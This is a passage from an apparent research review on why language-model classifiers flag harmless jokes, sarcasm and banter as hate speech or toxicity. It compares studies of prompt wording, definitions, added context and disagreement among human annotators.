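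The prompts also differed, because Zhang, Hangya and Fraser chose the wording that worked best for each model. LLaMA 2-Chat had to answer with a number and GPT-3.5 with a word. The researchers also discarded any answer that didn't begin with a valid label, which would exclude refusals. Comparing LLaMA 2-Chat with the same model before RLHF would have avoided most of these problems.

### Telling the model how common abuse is

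If a model flags too much because it overestimates how common abuse is, including the actual frequency in the prompt might help. Zhang, Hangya and Fraser tried this in two ways. One prompt gave the percentage of each label in the dataset's training data, and the other indicated only which labels were more common than others.

Both wordings reduced LLaMA 2-Chat's bias on Civil Comments, from +508% to +285% with percentages and to +94% without them. The reported scores imply that the wording without percentages cut false positives from about 2,090 to 600 but raised the number of missed toxic comments from about 55 to 220, out of 400. A moderator with limited time might well accept that trade-off, but someone measuring how much abuse a community suffers might not.

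The same wording made results worse on HASOC, where LLaMA 2-Chat had already flagged almost exactly the right number of posts. After the prompt stated that harmless posts were more common, the model flagged 67% too few, and its recall fell from about 61% to 24%.

Neither version helped GPT-3.5 on average. Percentages raised its average bias across the four datasets from +21% to +34%, and words lowered it to −37%. A third prompt, which described GPT-3.5's errors (for example, that it had labelled too many posts offensive), brought the average bias to −5%.

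That result is less impressive on individual comments. With the third prompt, GPT-3.5 flagged nearly the right number of comments on Civil Comments, and its false positive rate fell from 11% to 6%. But the share of toxic comments it caught also fell, from about 56% to 30%. Someone also has to label a sample of comments first to find out which mistake the model is making.

False information about label frequencies had the largest effects. Given percentages that made the three labels in Davidson's collection equally common, GPT-3.5 used "hate speech" about 12 times as often as it should have, and LLaMA 2-Chat almost stopped using it. Zhang, Hangya and Fraser recommend stating equal frequencies when the true ones are unknown, but their own results show that this is risky. On the four datasets with two labels, telling GPT-3.5 that half the texts were abusive raised its average bias from +21%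 to +117%, although saying in words that the labels were equally common did help LLaMA 2-Chat.

One sentence in the prompt therefore changed GPT-3.5's use of the hate speech label by far more than the four models had differed from each other on the same tweets. A model's rate of over-flagging depends on the prompt as well as on how its developer trained it.

### Models with little safety training

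Another approach is to compare models that had little safety training, often called "uncensored" models, with heavily safety-trained ones. Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026) did this for implicit and explicit hate speech in *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*. They also told the models to adopt political personas to see whether this changed the labels.

The safety-trained models scored 69.0% on what the study calls strict accuracy, compared with 64.1% for the uncensored models. The personas also influenced the safety-trained models less. In Selvaganapathy and Nasim's 2025 version of the paper, the safety-trained models scored 78.7% and the uncensored models the same 64.1%, so the lead shrank from about 15 points to five between versions.

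Even the smaller lead is evidence against the view that safety training simply makes a model's judgement worse. It is much weaker evidence about false alarms, because accuracy combines false alarms with missed hate speech. Suppose half of a set of texts are hateful. A model that catches 90% of those and flags 40% of the harmless texts is 75% accurate. One that catches 60% and flags 20% is only 70% accurate but produces half as many false alarms.

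Selvaganapathy and Nasim also report serious failures with irony in all the models. If models with very little safety training fail too, that training can't be the whole cause. But failures with irony can include missed hate as well as false alarms.

The models differ in more than safety training, so the paper does not attribute the difference in accuracy to safety training alone. Its preferred term is "censorship-as-deployed", meaning the restrictions on a model as people use it.

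*Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) compares more closely matched models. Each pair consists of a base model, which has had only the first stage of training, and a version of the same model that developers later tuned to follow instructions, so both have the same size and early training. The tuned versions were consistently better at telling toxic sentences from harmless ones. But safety is only part of the later training. A base model may do badly because it has not been taught to answer questions, regardless of what it has learnt about toxicity.

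None of these studies compared copies of one model from just before and just after its safety training, which would directly test whether the training makes the model mistake jokes for attacks. Researchers would give both copies the same harmless jokes and harmless plain comments, then calculate *f*<sub>j</sub> − *f*<sub>p</sub> for each. If safety training has this effect, the difference should be larger in the later copy. If both rates rise equally, the training has made the model more likely to flag harmless comments in general, with no special effect on jokes.

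### The same sentences in seven systems

Systems from safety-conscious developers disagree even about harmless sentences, which suggests that safety training does not have one predictable effect. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) tested seven systems on more than 1.3 million sentences generated from templates. Four were general language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. The other three were moderation services from OpenAI, Mistral and Google (Perspective).

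Most of the sentences were hateful. Each of these began with "all" or "some", named one of 125 groups and added a hostile phrase, usually followed by a call to act against the group. The groups ranged from religions to animal rights activists. On a scale from 0 to 1, Perspective gave the hateful sentences an average score of 0.51, GPT-4o gave 0.57 and Mistral's moderation service gave 0.94. For hateful sentences about "woke people", average scores ranged from 0.42 (OpenAI's moderation service) to 0.94.

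Part of this spread comes from differences in the scoring scales. Fasching and Lelkes estimate that OpenAI's service flags a sentence once its score passes 0.40, and Mistral's once it passes 0.63, so only OpenAI's would flag a sentence scoring 0.5. The general language models' cut-offs varied with the targeted group. Claude and GPT-4o classified nearly everything containing certain slurs as hate speech.

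The 318,750 positive sentences are more useful for studying false alarms. Most of the systems gave the sentences without slurs average scores below 0.02, but Mistral's service and Perspective averaged around 0.1. Perspective's average for positive sentences about "stupid people" was 0.60, apparently because of the word "stupid". Mistral's service gave scores above 0.99 to praise of Ku Klux Klan members, which is harder to call a mistake because many people would consider such praise hateful.

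The systems disagreed most on positive sentences that contained a slur, such as "All [slur] are great people". For sentences with racial slurs, especially against Black people, Claude gave scores between 0.86 and 1.00, while OpenAI's moderation service gave scores between 0.02 and 0.14. The service was more lenient even though OpenAI built it specifically to catch harmful content. How a system treats a slur seems to depend on what its developer counted as harm, which the amount of safety training alone wouldn't show.

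There are no human labels to show which system was right, and the answer may depend on who is speaking. Fasching and Lelkes have since begun comparing the scores with people's judgments, according to the Annenberg School for Communication at the University of Pennsylvania, where they work.

Mistral Large often refused to score sentences about a group if they contained a derogatory term, so its averages leave out many of the sentences where an effect of safety training would be easiest to see. The study also didn't test responses to banter, because its templates contain no jokes or conversation. It shows only how differently the systems respond to a group's name or a slur.

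### Whether newer models over-flag less

Developers may have reduced the problem since these models came out. In November 2026, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested eight language models on 766 Reddit posts from communities that discuss AI (*Anti-AI in the Wild*). Three experienced annotators had labelled 112 of the posts toxic, using only the title and text. The models received the annotators' final definition and rules, including one that criticism of an AI company isn't toxic unless it becomes rude.

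The paper reports precision and recall, which are enough to calculate the prediction bias. Recall divided by precision equals the number of flagged posts divided by the number of toxic ones, so

bias = recall / precision − 1.

| Model | Harmless posts flagged (of 654) | Toxic posts missed (of 112) | Prediction bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 20% | +29% |
| GPT-5-mini | 17% | 2% | +96% |
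| GPT-5.4-mini | 5% | 21% | +8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 10% | 11% | +46% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 11% | 26% | +37% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 6% | 21% | +16% |
| Kimi-K2 | 5% | 32% | −6% |
| GLM-4-32B | 2% | 62% | −48% |

OpenAI's three models didn't improve steadily from one release to the next. GPT-5-mini flagged harmless posts at twice the rate of GPT-4o-mini, though it missed almost no toxic ones. It also over-flagged on HateBench.

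GPT-5.4-mini seems better than GPT-4o-mini at telling toxic posts from harmless ones, because it flagged fewer harmless posts and missed about the same share of toxic ones. GLM-4-32B also flagged few harmless posts, but it missed most of the toxic ones, so it may just have flagged less overall.

These posts are very different from hate speech, because many of the toxic ones insult AI systems, AI companies or people on the other side of an argument about AI, none of which is a protected group. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also ran each model only once. Two larger OpenAI models show no sign of progress on jokes. In the study by Sharshar and colleagues, GPT-5.2 flagged slightly more of the safe English jokes than the older GPT-4o did.

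GPT-5-mini may flag more than GPT-4o-mini because it reasons through a question before answering, which GPT-4o-mini does not do. But the two models also differ in many other ways, including their training data. A fairer test would compare a single model with reasoning on and off.

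## Experiments that change the question or add context

In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues had Alibaba's Qwen3.5 label 25,974 German TikTok comments with reasoning on and again with it off. Reasoning made little difference, as the model labelled 30.6% of the comments hostile to immigrants with reasoning and 32.0% without. Replacing one overall question with two narrower ones had a much larger effect, lowering the share that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labelled hostile from 30.2% to 21.8%.

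Some false alarms may come from the prompt rather than a fixed inability to understand comments. Others may occur because the model isn't shown the surrounding conversation, in which case adding it should help.

### One question or two

The comments appeared under videos from six German political parties, and the researchers used another model to pick out those about immigration. In one version, GPT-5.2 chose between "anti-immigrant" and "not anti-immigrant". In the other, it answered two yes-or-no questions. The first was whether the comment refers to immigrants, refugees, foreigners or immigration policy. The second was whether it portrays these people negatively, for example through hostility, stereotypes or blame for social problems. A comment counted as anti-immigrant only if both answers were yes.

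Six people labelled 5,000 of the comments using the same two questions. They confirmed 49% of GPT-5.2's positive labels when it answered one question and 61% when it answered two.

GPT-5.2 with two questions probably still flagged too many comments as anti-immigrant, by about three percentage points instead of the eleven with one question. It flagged 21.8% of the whole pool, and people flagged 21.7% of the main test set, but these figures aren't directly comparable because the test set overrepresents hostile comments. The researchers chose its 5,000 comments so that 40% were ones GPT-5.2 had flagged with one question, compared with 30% of the whole pool. People flagged about 49% of those comments and about 6% of the rest. Applying these rates to the whole pool suggests that people would have flagged roughly 19% of it.

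The fairest comparison uses the 5,000 comments that both people and models labelled. If *a* is the share of comments on which a model and people agree, *m* the share the model flags and *h* the share people flag, then

false positives as a share of all comments = (1 − *a* + *m* − *h*) / 2.

People flagged 22.8% of these comments. The other rates follow from the published agreement figures.

| Model and prompt | Comments flagged | Harmless comments flagged | Hostile comments missed |
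|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one question | 40.0% | 27% | 15% |
| GPT-5.2, two questions | 28.1% | 15% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5, two questions, reasoning on | 37.3% | 24% | 17% |
| Qwen3.5, two questions, reasoning off | 38.9% | 26% | 17% |

When asked two questions instead of one, GPT-5.2 produced about 460 fewer false positives but missed about 130 more hostile comments. Part of the change comes from a stricter standard for calling a comment hostile, but overall agreement still rose from 76.0% to 82.6%. The sample somewhat exaggerates the benefit because the researchers deliberately included extra comments that the single question had flagged. Only one person labelled each of 3,800 of the comments, so some of the apparent errors may be the labeller's rather than the model's.

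Qwen3.5 flagged far more harmless comments than GPT-5.2 did when asked the same two questions. The researchers never tested Qwen3.5 with the single question, so we can't tell whether splitting the question helped.

### Where splitting the question helped

Hakimi and colleagues used a program to sort the comments into 22 topics. The table shows the share of comments labelled anti-immigrant in five of those topics.

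| Topic (number of comments) | People | GPT-5.2, one question | GPT-5.2, two questions | Qwen3.5, two questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal hostility (213) | 13% | 35% | 16% | 40% |
| Welfare and economic competition (293) | 33% | 62% | 34% | 49% |
| Angela Merkel and the events of 2015 (218) | 18% | 44% | 39% | 43% |
| Border control (51) | 33% | 78% | 82% | 88% |
| Islam (38) | 66% | 87% | 63% | 92% |

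On personal hostility, GPT-5.2's rate exceeded people's by 22.5 percentage points with one question but only 2.8 with two. On border control, the gap stayed very large, at 45 points with one question and 49 with two. Only 51 comments are about borders, but a gap that size is too large to be chance.

GPT-5.2, prompted with two questions, flagged nearly the same share of comments about Islam as people did, but agreed with them on only half of the comments. It wrongly flagged about nine and missed about ten.

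The researchers infer that the single question let GPT-5.2 take a shortcut. It tended to flag comments that had a negative tone and a word connected with immigration, even when the negativity was about a politician or a policy. Answering the two questions separately would interrupt this by making the model consider whether the comment portrays the immigrants themselves negatively. The pattern across topics fits this explanation. In one of the over-flagged border comments, the writer complains about the government by asking who caused all this in 2015.

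However, the prompts differed in more than the number of questions. Under the single question, opposition to immigration policy counted as anti-immigrant, while the portrayal question concerned how a comment depicts people. The two-question version also required a one-sentence reason for each answer, and its guidelines were in German instead of English. Any of these differences could have lowered the number of flags. Isolating the effect of splitting the question would have required a single question with the same definition and the same request for reasons.

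The wording may also explain some of the models' trouble with comments about borders, because the guidelines for the portrayal question list demands for stricter borders as a form of negative portrayal. Human labellers received the same guidelines but may have applied them less literally. An outside expert who relabelled 120 comments noted several that took a restrictive position on immigration without clearly demeaning anyone, and labelled them harmless.

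### What two questions would do to a joke

The study didn't label jokes and covered hostility to only one kind of group, but we can apply the two prompts to an invented comment. Under a video blaming immigrants for the state of the country, somebody writes, "Right, and the refugees made my train late as well." The commenter is mocking people who blame refugees for everything.

When asked only one question, a model that takes the comment literally will flag it, because the definition of "anti-immigrant" includes blaming immigrants for social problems. If the model notices the sarcasm, it probably won't flag the comment, because the researchers told it to label anything ambiguous or sarcastic "not anti-immigrant".

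When the question is split in two, the answer to the reference question is clearly yes. A model that reads the comment literally will also answer yes to the portrayal question, because the comment appears to blame refugees for a delay. To answer no, it has to recognise whose opinion the commenter is echoing. Splitting the question therefore shows where the mistake happens but doesn't prevent it, and the two-question guidelines have no special rule for sarcasm.

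That rule isn't clearly an improvement. If somebody writes "Wonderful, another boatload of brain surgeons" about refugees, a model that follows the rule will recognise the sarcasm but fail to flag the contempt.

Classifiers can misread sarcasm whether they are trained on labels from people or from language models. One real comment in the study combines a line about taking people as they are, the word "Leitkultur" and an emoji that signals sarcasm. Leitkultur, or "leading culture", is the idea that immigrants should adopt the majority's culture. The writer could be mocking that idea or mocking tolerance. The researchers trained smaller classifiers on labels from people, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5, and all three kinds gave the comment the same wrong label with about 90% confidence.

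Banter that doesn't mention a group is a more promising case. For hate speech in general, the two questions might be whether the comment refers to a protected group and whether it attacks that group. Owen's comment about the toast doesn't refer to a protected group, so a model could avoid calling it hate speech without understanding that he is joking. The large improvement on personal hostility suggests that this would work for GPT-5.2.

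It might not work for Qwen3.5, which flagged 40% of the personal hostility even with two questions. The outside expert disagreed with Qwen3.5 on 29 of the 120 comments, 26 of which Qwen3.5 had flagged and the expert had not. Some of those 26 were short remarks whose connection to immigration, if any, would have been clear only from the video. A model that fills in a group that a comment doesn't mention could do the same with "people like you".

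### Supplying a definition

If models flag insults because their default concept of hate speech is too broad, giving them a definition should help. Some evidence suggests that the default is loose. Xiong (2026), in *Which definition of hate speech*, asked Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 about individual criteria for hate speech without supplying a definition. The models identified target groups well but misapplied a criterion about whether the target group is dominant in society, labelling almost all hostile speech "dominating".

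Bunovska (2026), in *The Alignment of Large Language Models' Responses to Subjective Variations*, measured how giving a model a definition of hate speech affects false positives. The thesis tested two small models, Flan-T5-XL and Qwen2.5-3B, on 3,634 sentences from an extended version of HateCheck. Each model labelled every sentence first without a definition and then with each of six: Bulgarian law, Croatian law, Meta's policy, Reddit's policy, and two that Bunovska built from an academic framework. Bunovska also relabelled the sentences to match each definition. The table shows false positive rates for four of the definitions.

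| Definition | Flan-T5-XL, without | Flan-T5-XL, with | Qwen2.5-3B, without | Qwen2.5-3B, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian law | 43% | 29% | 66% | 56% |
| Meta's policy | 43% | 32% | 66% | 70% |
| Reddit's policy | 54% | 39% | 74% | 68% |
| Bulgarian law | 66% | 54% | 82% | 77% |

Definitions usually helped, improving Flan-T5-XL by 9 to 15 percentage points and Qwen2.5-3B by less. But Meta's policy made Qwen2.5-3B slightly worse, and false positive rates remained high throughout.

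Many of these false positives are still hateful in the ordinary sense. Bulgarian law doesn't protect people on the basis of gender or sexual orientation, so a hateful sentence about women counts as a false positive if a model flags it under that definition. Croatian law covers far more groups, so the Croatian row is a better guide to over-flagging. Bunovska also read ten sentences whose labels the definitions had corrected at least once. Among those about women, the corrections were less dependable when a sentence contained a reclaimed slur or a negation, both of which matter for jokes.

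Adding a definition of hate speech affects other models differently. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, it made Llama 3 flag more harmless text and miss less hate, while another model flagged less harmless text. This result and Dragomir's finding that some errors persisted under all seven definitions tried suggest that a definition mostly shifts a model's threshold for flagging text, in a direction that is hard to predict.

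For this claim, what a prompt says about sarcasm may matter more than how it defines hate speech. The same taxonomy study found that models caught more implicit hate after the definition stated that hate can take the form of irony or sarcasm. That addition might also make them flag more harmless irony. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) includes an abuse-labelling prompt, written by an automatic prompt optimiser, that says sarcasm, ridicule and dismissive mockery can be toxic even without profanity or a threat. A model that flags a sarcastic comment under that prompt may be following its instructions, but the same flag would be a mistake under Hakimi and colleagues' single question.

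### Changing the format but not the wording

Small choices in how the task is presented also change the labels. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) kept the definitions and basic instructions the same, but asked about offensive language and hate speech either separately, or together in either order. They also gave the model either one tweet at a time or six at once, and either did or didn't ask for a confidence score. They ran the 12 resulting designs three times on each of seven models, using the same 3,000 tweets.

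The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and the design. The average across designs was 18.6% for GPT-5.4 and 39.8% for the older GPT-4o-mini.

Asking about offensive language first raised the share labelled hate speech by an average of 2.3 percentage points compared with asking separately, even though it gave the models another label for a rude joke. The effect varied so much between models that this average does not reliably predict the effect on any one of them. Presenting six tweets at once raised the hate speech share for three models and lowered it for four.

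Repeating the same test doesn't reveal how sensitive a model's labels are to the test's format. When Reiter and colleagues repeated the same design, agreement beyond chance, measured by kappa, was typically 0.91. When they changed the design, it was typically 0.76. People are sensitive to format too, but less so. The share of items labelled hate speech had a standard deviation across formats of 2.7 percentage points for human annotators and 5.1 for the models, although people and models didn't receive the same set of formats.

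These figures show how many tweets the models flagged, not how many they flagged wrongly, so they don't show which design is best. They do weaken any claim that a given model over-flags jokes by a certain amount, because changing the format could change that amount, just as Zhang, Hangya and Fraser found with label frequencies in the prompt.

### Adding the scene

More context should help if missing context causes the errors. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (Kang, Gong and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark that tests this with mock politeness, in which a speaker attacks someone in courteous words. It uses lines from *Empresses in the Palace*, a Chinese television drama about rivalry at court. In one scene, a consort tells a newly pregnant rival how blessed she is to have conceived in only a few days. Everyone present knows that the Emperor has hardly visited the rival, so the compliment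 implies that the child isn't his.

Models answered multiple-choice questions about what the speaker meant, what a listener privately concluded, and whether the line was polite, mock polite or openly rude. The correct answers came from 47 hours of expert commentary on the series. The table shows accuracy on 216 questions for Google's Gemma-4-31B and the much smaller Qwen3-8B.

| Information in the prompt | Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3-8B |
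|---|---|---|
| Dialogue only | 62.0% | 44.0% |
| Full scene | 65.7% | 40.7% |
| Full scene and a definition of mock politeness | 61.1% | 29.2% |
| Full scene and expert commentary | 85.2% | 60.6% |

When the scene was added, Gemma answered only eight more questions correctly, which could easily be chance, and Qwen3-8B did slightly worse. Adding the definition lowered both models' accuracy. The definition describes polite words that conceal an attack, so it may have led the models to identify attacks in lines that contained none, though Kang and colleagues don't report which answers changed.

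The commentary produced a large gain, but it isn't comparable to background information because it contains the expert's interpretation of the line in question, and the correct answers come from the same commentary. A moderator's equivalent would be a note attached to Owen's comment explaining that he is teasing Ruth. Gemma still got 15% of the questions wrong, which is perhaps more surprising than the improvement.

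Mock politeness is also the reverse of banter, because it expresses hostility in friendly words. A model that overpredicts hostility would do well on much of this benchmark and badly on banter, so the results are only indirect evidence. Newer models also do better on parts of the task. On a separate public set of 106 lines, GPT-6 Astra classified the type of politeness correctly 90% of the time and Gemma-4-31B 75%.

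### Adding the previous comment

In a real thread, the easiest context to add is the comment that somebody is replying to. *"You" Is Not Toxic*, by Yue and Vance, does this after first showing that the word "you" causes false alarms. When they changed "you" to "they" in replies that fewer than a fifth of human raters had called toxic, the share that Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged fell from 28.4% to 19.5%. Changing "they" to "you" in similar replies raised it from 9.8% to 14.6%. For instance, Haiku flagged a reply recommending that "you" read an awesome article but passed it when the pronoun was "they". The pronoun swap is the test needed for Owen's "you absolute muppet", though it measures toxicity and not hate speech.

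The previous comment should help, because it shows that "you" is just the person being replied to. Human raters who could see it called 1.2% of a set of replies toxic, compared with 7.2% for the original raters, who saw each reply alone. The two groups were different people, so context may not explain the whole difference.

Haiku didn't benefit in the same way. People don't label replies as toxic more often further down a thread, but Haiku does, because later replies contain more second-person words. When Haiku saw only the reply, its toxicity rate rose by 1.29 percentage points more per level of the thread than the human rate did. Including the previous comment increased this difference to 1.59 points. For the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the difference was about 1.4 points with or without the previous comment.

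In exchanges where the reply or the comment before it addressed somebody, changing the pronouns in both removed only about a quarter of Haiku's error. Yue and Vance conclude that models also react to something else in an exchange. One possibility is that a heated earlier comment makes even a mild reply seem hostile. That would be a problem for banter, where one playful insult often follows another.

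Background knowledge can mislead a classifier. In *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025), a language model wrote background information for each post, and a classifier used it to label the post. One post warned people what becoming a "groyper", a member of a far-right online movement, does to their lives. The classifier wrongly labelled it hateful after receiving a long description of groypers and their ideology. In other cases, the background made the classifier miss hate it had previously caught. Facts about a topic don't reveal the speaker's attitude to it, which readers most need to know when interpreting sarcasm.

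### Adding the relationship

The closest test to Owen and Ruth's situation is about quarrels. In *Words Like Knives*, Shen, Yerukola and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to write conversations between friends, relatives and romantic partners. They gave each conversation two backstories, one that made a character's behaviour more sympathetic and one that made it less so. For example, a mother who tells her daughter to spend more time at home might be grieving in one backstory and controlling in the other.

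People read 120 of these conversations with one backstory or the other and rated how problematic each line was on a four-point scale. They judged the character's lines more harshly when they had read the unsympathetic backstory, though the effect on single lines was small. GPT-4o, Llama 4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro then rated the same lines with increasing context. The table gives F1 scores, where higher means closer agreement with the human ratings.

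| Model and backstory | Line alone | With the conversation | With the backstory too |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, sympathetic | 43.6 | 46.0 | 48.1 |
| GPT-4o, unsympathetic | 41.6 | 43.0 | 45.6 |
| Llama 4, sympathetic | 42.7 | 48.1 | 49.4 |
| Llama 4, unsympathetic | 43.8 | 52.8 | 37.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, sympathetic | 42.7 | 46.0 | 46.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, unsympathetic | 42.1 | 45.3 | 37.4 |

The conversation helped every model, unlike in the study of Claude. The sympathetic backstory added little, and none of its gains was statistically significant. The unsympathetic backstory helped GPT-4o but made the other two models much worse.

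In Shen and colleagues' error analysis, Llama 4 and Gemini rated lines from a character with an unsympathetic backstory as more problematic than people did. The models seem to have given too much weight to the character's unfavourable portrayal when rating what the character said. This is evidence against the paper's suggestion that the models may have treated the backstory as an excuse for the character's behaviour.

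The sympathetic backstory is more relevant to banter. GPT-4o and Gemini rated lines with it slightly less problematic than people did, the opposite of over-flagging, while Llama 4 rated them slightly more problematic. These results may not apply to banter, though, because a sympathetic character in a quarrel may still mean to hurt someone, unlike a friend who is teasing. The earlier experiment with friends at a casual dinner doesn't show whether models over-flag banter either, because it measured the replies they wrote to jokes, not whether they would flag them.

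A direct test would give a model Owen's unchanged comment in four versions: alone, with the photograph of the toast, with Ruth's reply about the soup, and with a statement that the two are old friends. People would label the same four versions. The researchers would also need to attach the same friendly details to sincere abuse, including attacks on protected groups. If a model stopped flagging those as well, it would have learned only to treat comments between friends as harmless.

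## Disagreement among the human annotators

When a model's labels are tested against human labels and the annotators disagree, a "false positive" may only mean that most of them chose a different label from the model's. Sarcasm and jokes are among the comments that annotators disagree about most.

### What a majority label hides

Suppose five annotators read the comment "Incredible, given that women can't read maps" under a story about a yacht. Three take it as a joke about sexists and label it harmless, while the other two take it as a joke about women and label it hateful. The dataset records only the majority label, "harmless", so a model that flags the comment is marked wrong, just as if all five annotators had found it harmless. If one of the three had labeled the comment hateful instead, the same flag would have counted as correct.

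A comment's label depends heavily on who is on the panel. If 40% of possible annotators would flag a comment as hateful, a majority of a random panel of five will still flag it about 32% of the time.

For *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021), Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues had five Americans label each of 10,753 tweets about Covid-19, the 2020 US election and Black Lives Matter as offensive or not. The annotators were unanimous on 42% of the tweets, split four to one on 29% and three to two on 28%. They voted three to two that "Set fire to Fox News (metaphorically)" was not offensive, and by the same margin that a tweet using a swear word to express love for Black Lives Matter was. Splits are probably rarer on Twitter as a whole, because the researchers deliberately picked many tweets on which automatic classifiers disagreed.

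Carelessness explains very few of these splits. In Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023), *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, a linguist coded the likely reason for 1,518 of the three-to-two votes and attributed only two to careless labelling. The researchers had already screened out unreliable annotators, so few careless mistakes were likely to remain. The linguist attributed 996 of the votes to the annotators' own views, such as their politics or their tolerance of swearing, 302 to ambiguity, including sarcasm and wordplay, and most of the rest to missing context. These are guesses about why strangers disagreed, and about 40% of all the tweets coded seemed to have more than one cause of disagreement.

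*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) reports hate labels for 1,580 posts from five annotators in each of five countries: Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States. The majority labels from all five countries agreed on only 56% of the posts. Two of the researchers then examined 400 posts on which the countries differed and found that sarcasm was the most common single reason, ahead of personal bias and swearing. The objection about lost votes is therefore likely to matter more for sarcasm and jokes than for most other comments.

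### Krippendorff's alpha

Researchers often summarise agreement with a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha. It compares how often annotators disagree with how often they would disagree if someone shuffled all their labels at random among the comments:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

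In the votes that Leonardelli and colleagues collected, two annotators of the same tweet disagreed 29% of the time. Since 34% of all the votes were "offensive", two votes drawn at random from the whole dataset would differ 2 × 0.34 × 0.66, or 45%, of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.29/0.45, or about 0.36. This is much lower than the raw agreement of 71% because annotators would have agreed 55% of the time by chance.

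An alpha of this size is normal for hate speech. Within the countries Lee and colleagues studied, alpha ranged from 0.34 in Singapore to 0.46 in the United States. Annotators agree even less about sarcasm. *Getting Reliable Annotations for Sarcasm in Online Dialogues* (2017) cites an alpha of 0.23 for whether a forum post was sarcastic, compared with 0.68 for whether it disagreed with another post.

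Annotators could all agree that a comment is sincere and still be wrong. *iSarcasm* (2019) points out that outsiders' labels may not match what the writer meant.

### How models do when people are split

Lu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Capabilities of Large Language Models in Detecting Offensive Language*, tested twelve models zero-shot on the same 10,753 tweets. The six commercial models averaged 88% accuracy on tweets that annotators labelled unanimously, 72% on those with a four-to-one vote and 57% on those with a three-to-two vote. GPT-4o, the most accurate, scored 94%, 81% and 60%. Newer models have since replaced all twelve.

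When five annotators split three to two on a yes-or-no question, exactly 60% of their labels match the majority, so a model with 60% accuracy on those tweets does as well as the annotators. It therefore makes more sense to compare how often models and individual annotators flagged tweets that the majority found harmless. The models' rates below follow from their reported accuracy and F1 scores.

| | All five said harmless | Four of five said harmless | Three of five said harmless |
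|---|---|---|---|
| Individual annotators | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 19% | 39% |
| Claude 3.5 | 8% | 29% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10% | 36% | 63% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 20% | 53% | 77% |
| GPT-3.5 | 25% | 54% | 73% |

GPT-4o flagged contested tweets about as often as the annotators did. It had 1,247 false positives in all, and at least one annotator had also flagged the tweet in 84% of them. For GPT-4o, then, the objection is largely right. (The share would be lower on ordinary tweets, fewer of which are contested.)

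The objection is much less convincing for Gemini 1.5 and GPT-3.5, which flagged far more harmless tweets than individual annotators did at every level of agreement. Lu and colleagues conclude that models tend to label a tweet offensive when people are unsure. On average, the models were right about only 46% of the tweets that three of the five annotators had found harmless. GPT-4o is an exception, since it also missed 41% of the tweets that three of the five had found offensive.

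Lu and colleagues tested whether models are less certain about tweets that divide people. They asked each model about each tweet five times, with increasing randomness in its answers, and took the share of "offensive" answers as its confidence. Even on tweets that split the annotators three to two, the models mostly gave the same answer each time, with a kappa between runs above 0.75.

They also measured the squared difference between this confidence and the share of annotators who had voted "offensive". On the three-to-two tweets, a model that was always certain and right 60% of the time would average 0.24, and one that always answered "fifty-fifty" would average 0.01. GPT-4o averaged 0.19, much closer to the score of the always-certain model.

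Repeatedly asking a model whether a tweet is offensive may be a bad way to find out whether it predicts disagreement among people. The model could give the same answer every time while predicting that 40% of people would reject it. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared repeated sampling with asking a model directly what share of annotators would say yes. On items that had strongly divided people, the direct question gave the better estimate in 98% of the comparisons.

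Ni and colleagues also found that models trained to reason on problems with a single correct answer, such as mathematics, were usually worse than ordinary chat models at predicting deep splits among annotators. In a small sample of cases, the reasoning models mostly assumed that everyone would apply the guidelines the same way. But the difference was small for hate speech. On the most contested Gab posts, the reasoning models' estimates were off by 22 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for chat models told to think step by step.

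### How much the annotators' backgrounds matter

Hate speech labels can vary with who assigns them. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi, Cima et al., 2025; first released in 2024) used about 136,000 labels from more than 8,000 annotators whose age, gender, race, religion and politics were known. It compared how annotators with and without a given trait labeled posts about a given group, and found significant differences in 900 of 1,950 comparisons.

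Annotators were only slightly stricter about hate against their own group. Of 29 traits that annotators and targets could share, 16 made a significant difference. Annotators who shared the trait were stricter for ten of these and more lenient for the other six.

Giorgi and colleagues then gave a small language model, Solar, each annotator's profile and had it label the same posts as if it were that person. With the model's labels, only 65 of the 1,950 comparisons were significant. Where both the annotators and the model showed a bias, the strength and direction of the model's bias were almost unrelated to those of the annotators' bias.

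Much newer models still have trouble representing the views of different groups. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, March 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and other models by having them rate Reddit comments for offensiveness from 1 to 5. The paper used each model's ratings to estimate the average rating given by people in each of three age groups, with a range around each estimate that was supposed to contain the group's true average at least 90% of the time. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-5.2's ranges did so only 11.7% of the time.

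This failure is partly due to the test's design, because a model that isn't told who is rating gives one set of ratings, which can't match several groups whose ratings differ. But telling GPT-5.2 to answer as a person with a particular background raised the figure only to 13.3%. Including a few labelled examples raised it to 53.3%, and correcting the model's ratings with a modest number of human ones raised it to 95%. The result doesn't show that GPT-5.2 over-flags, because ratings that are too lenient would also miss the true average.

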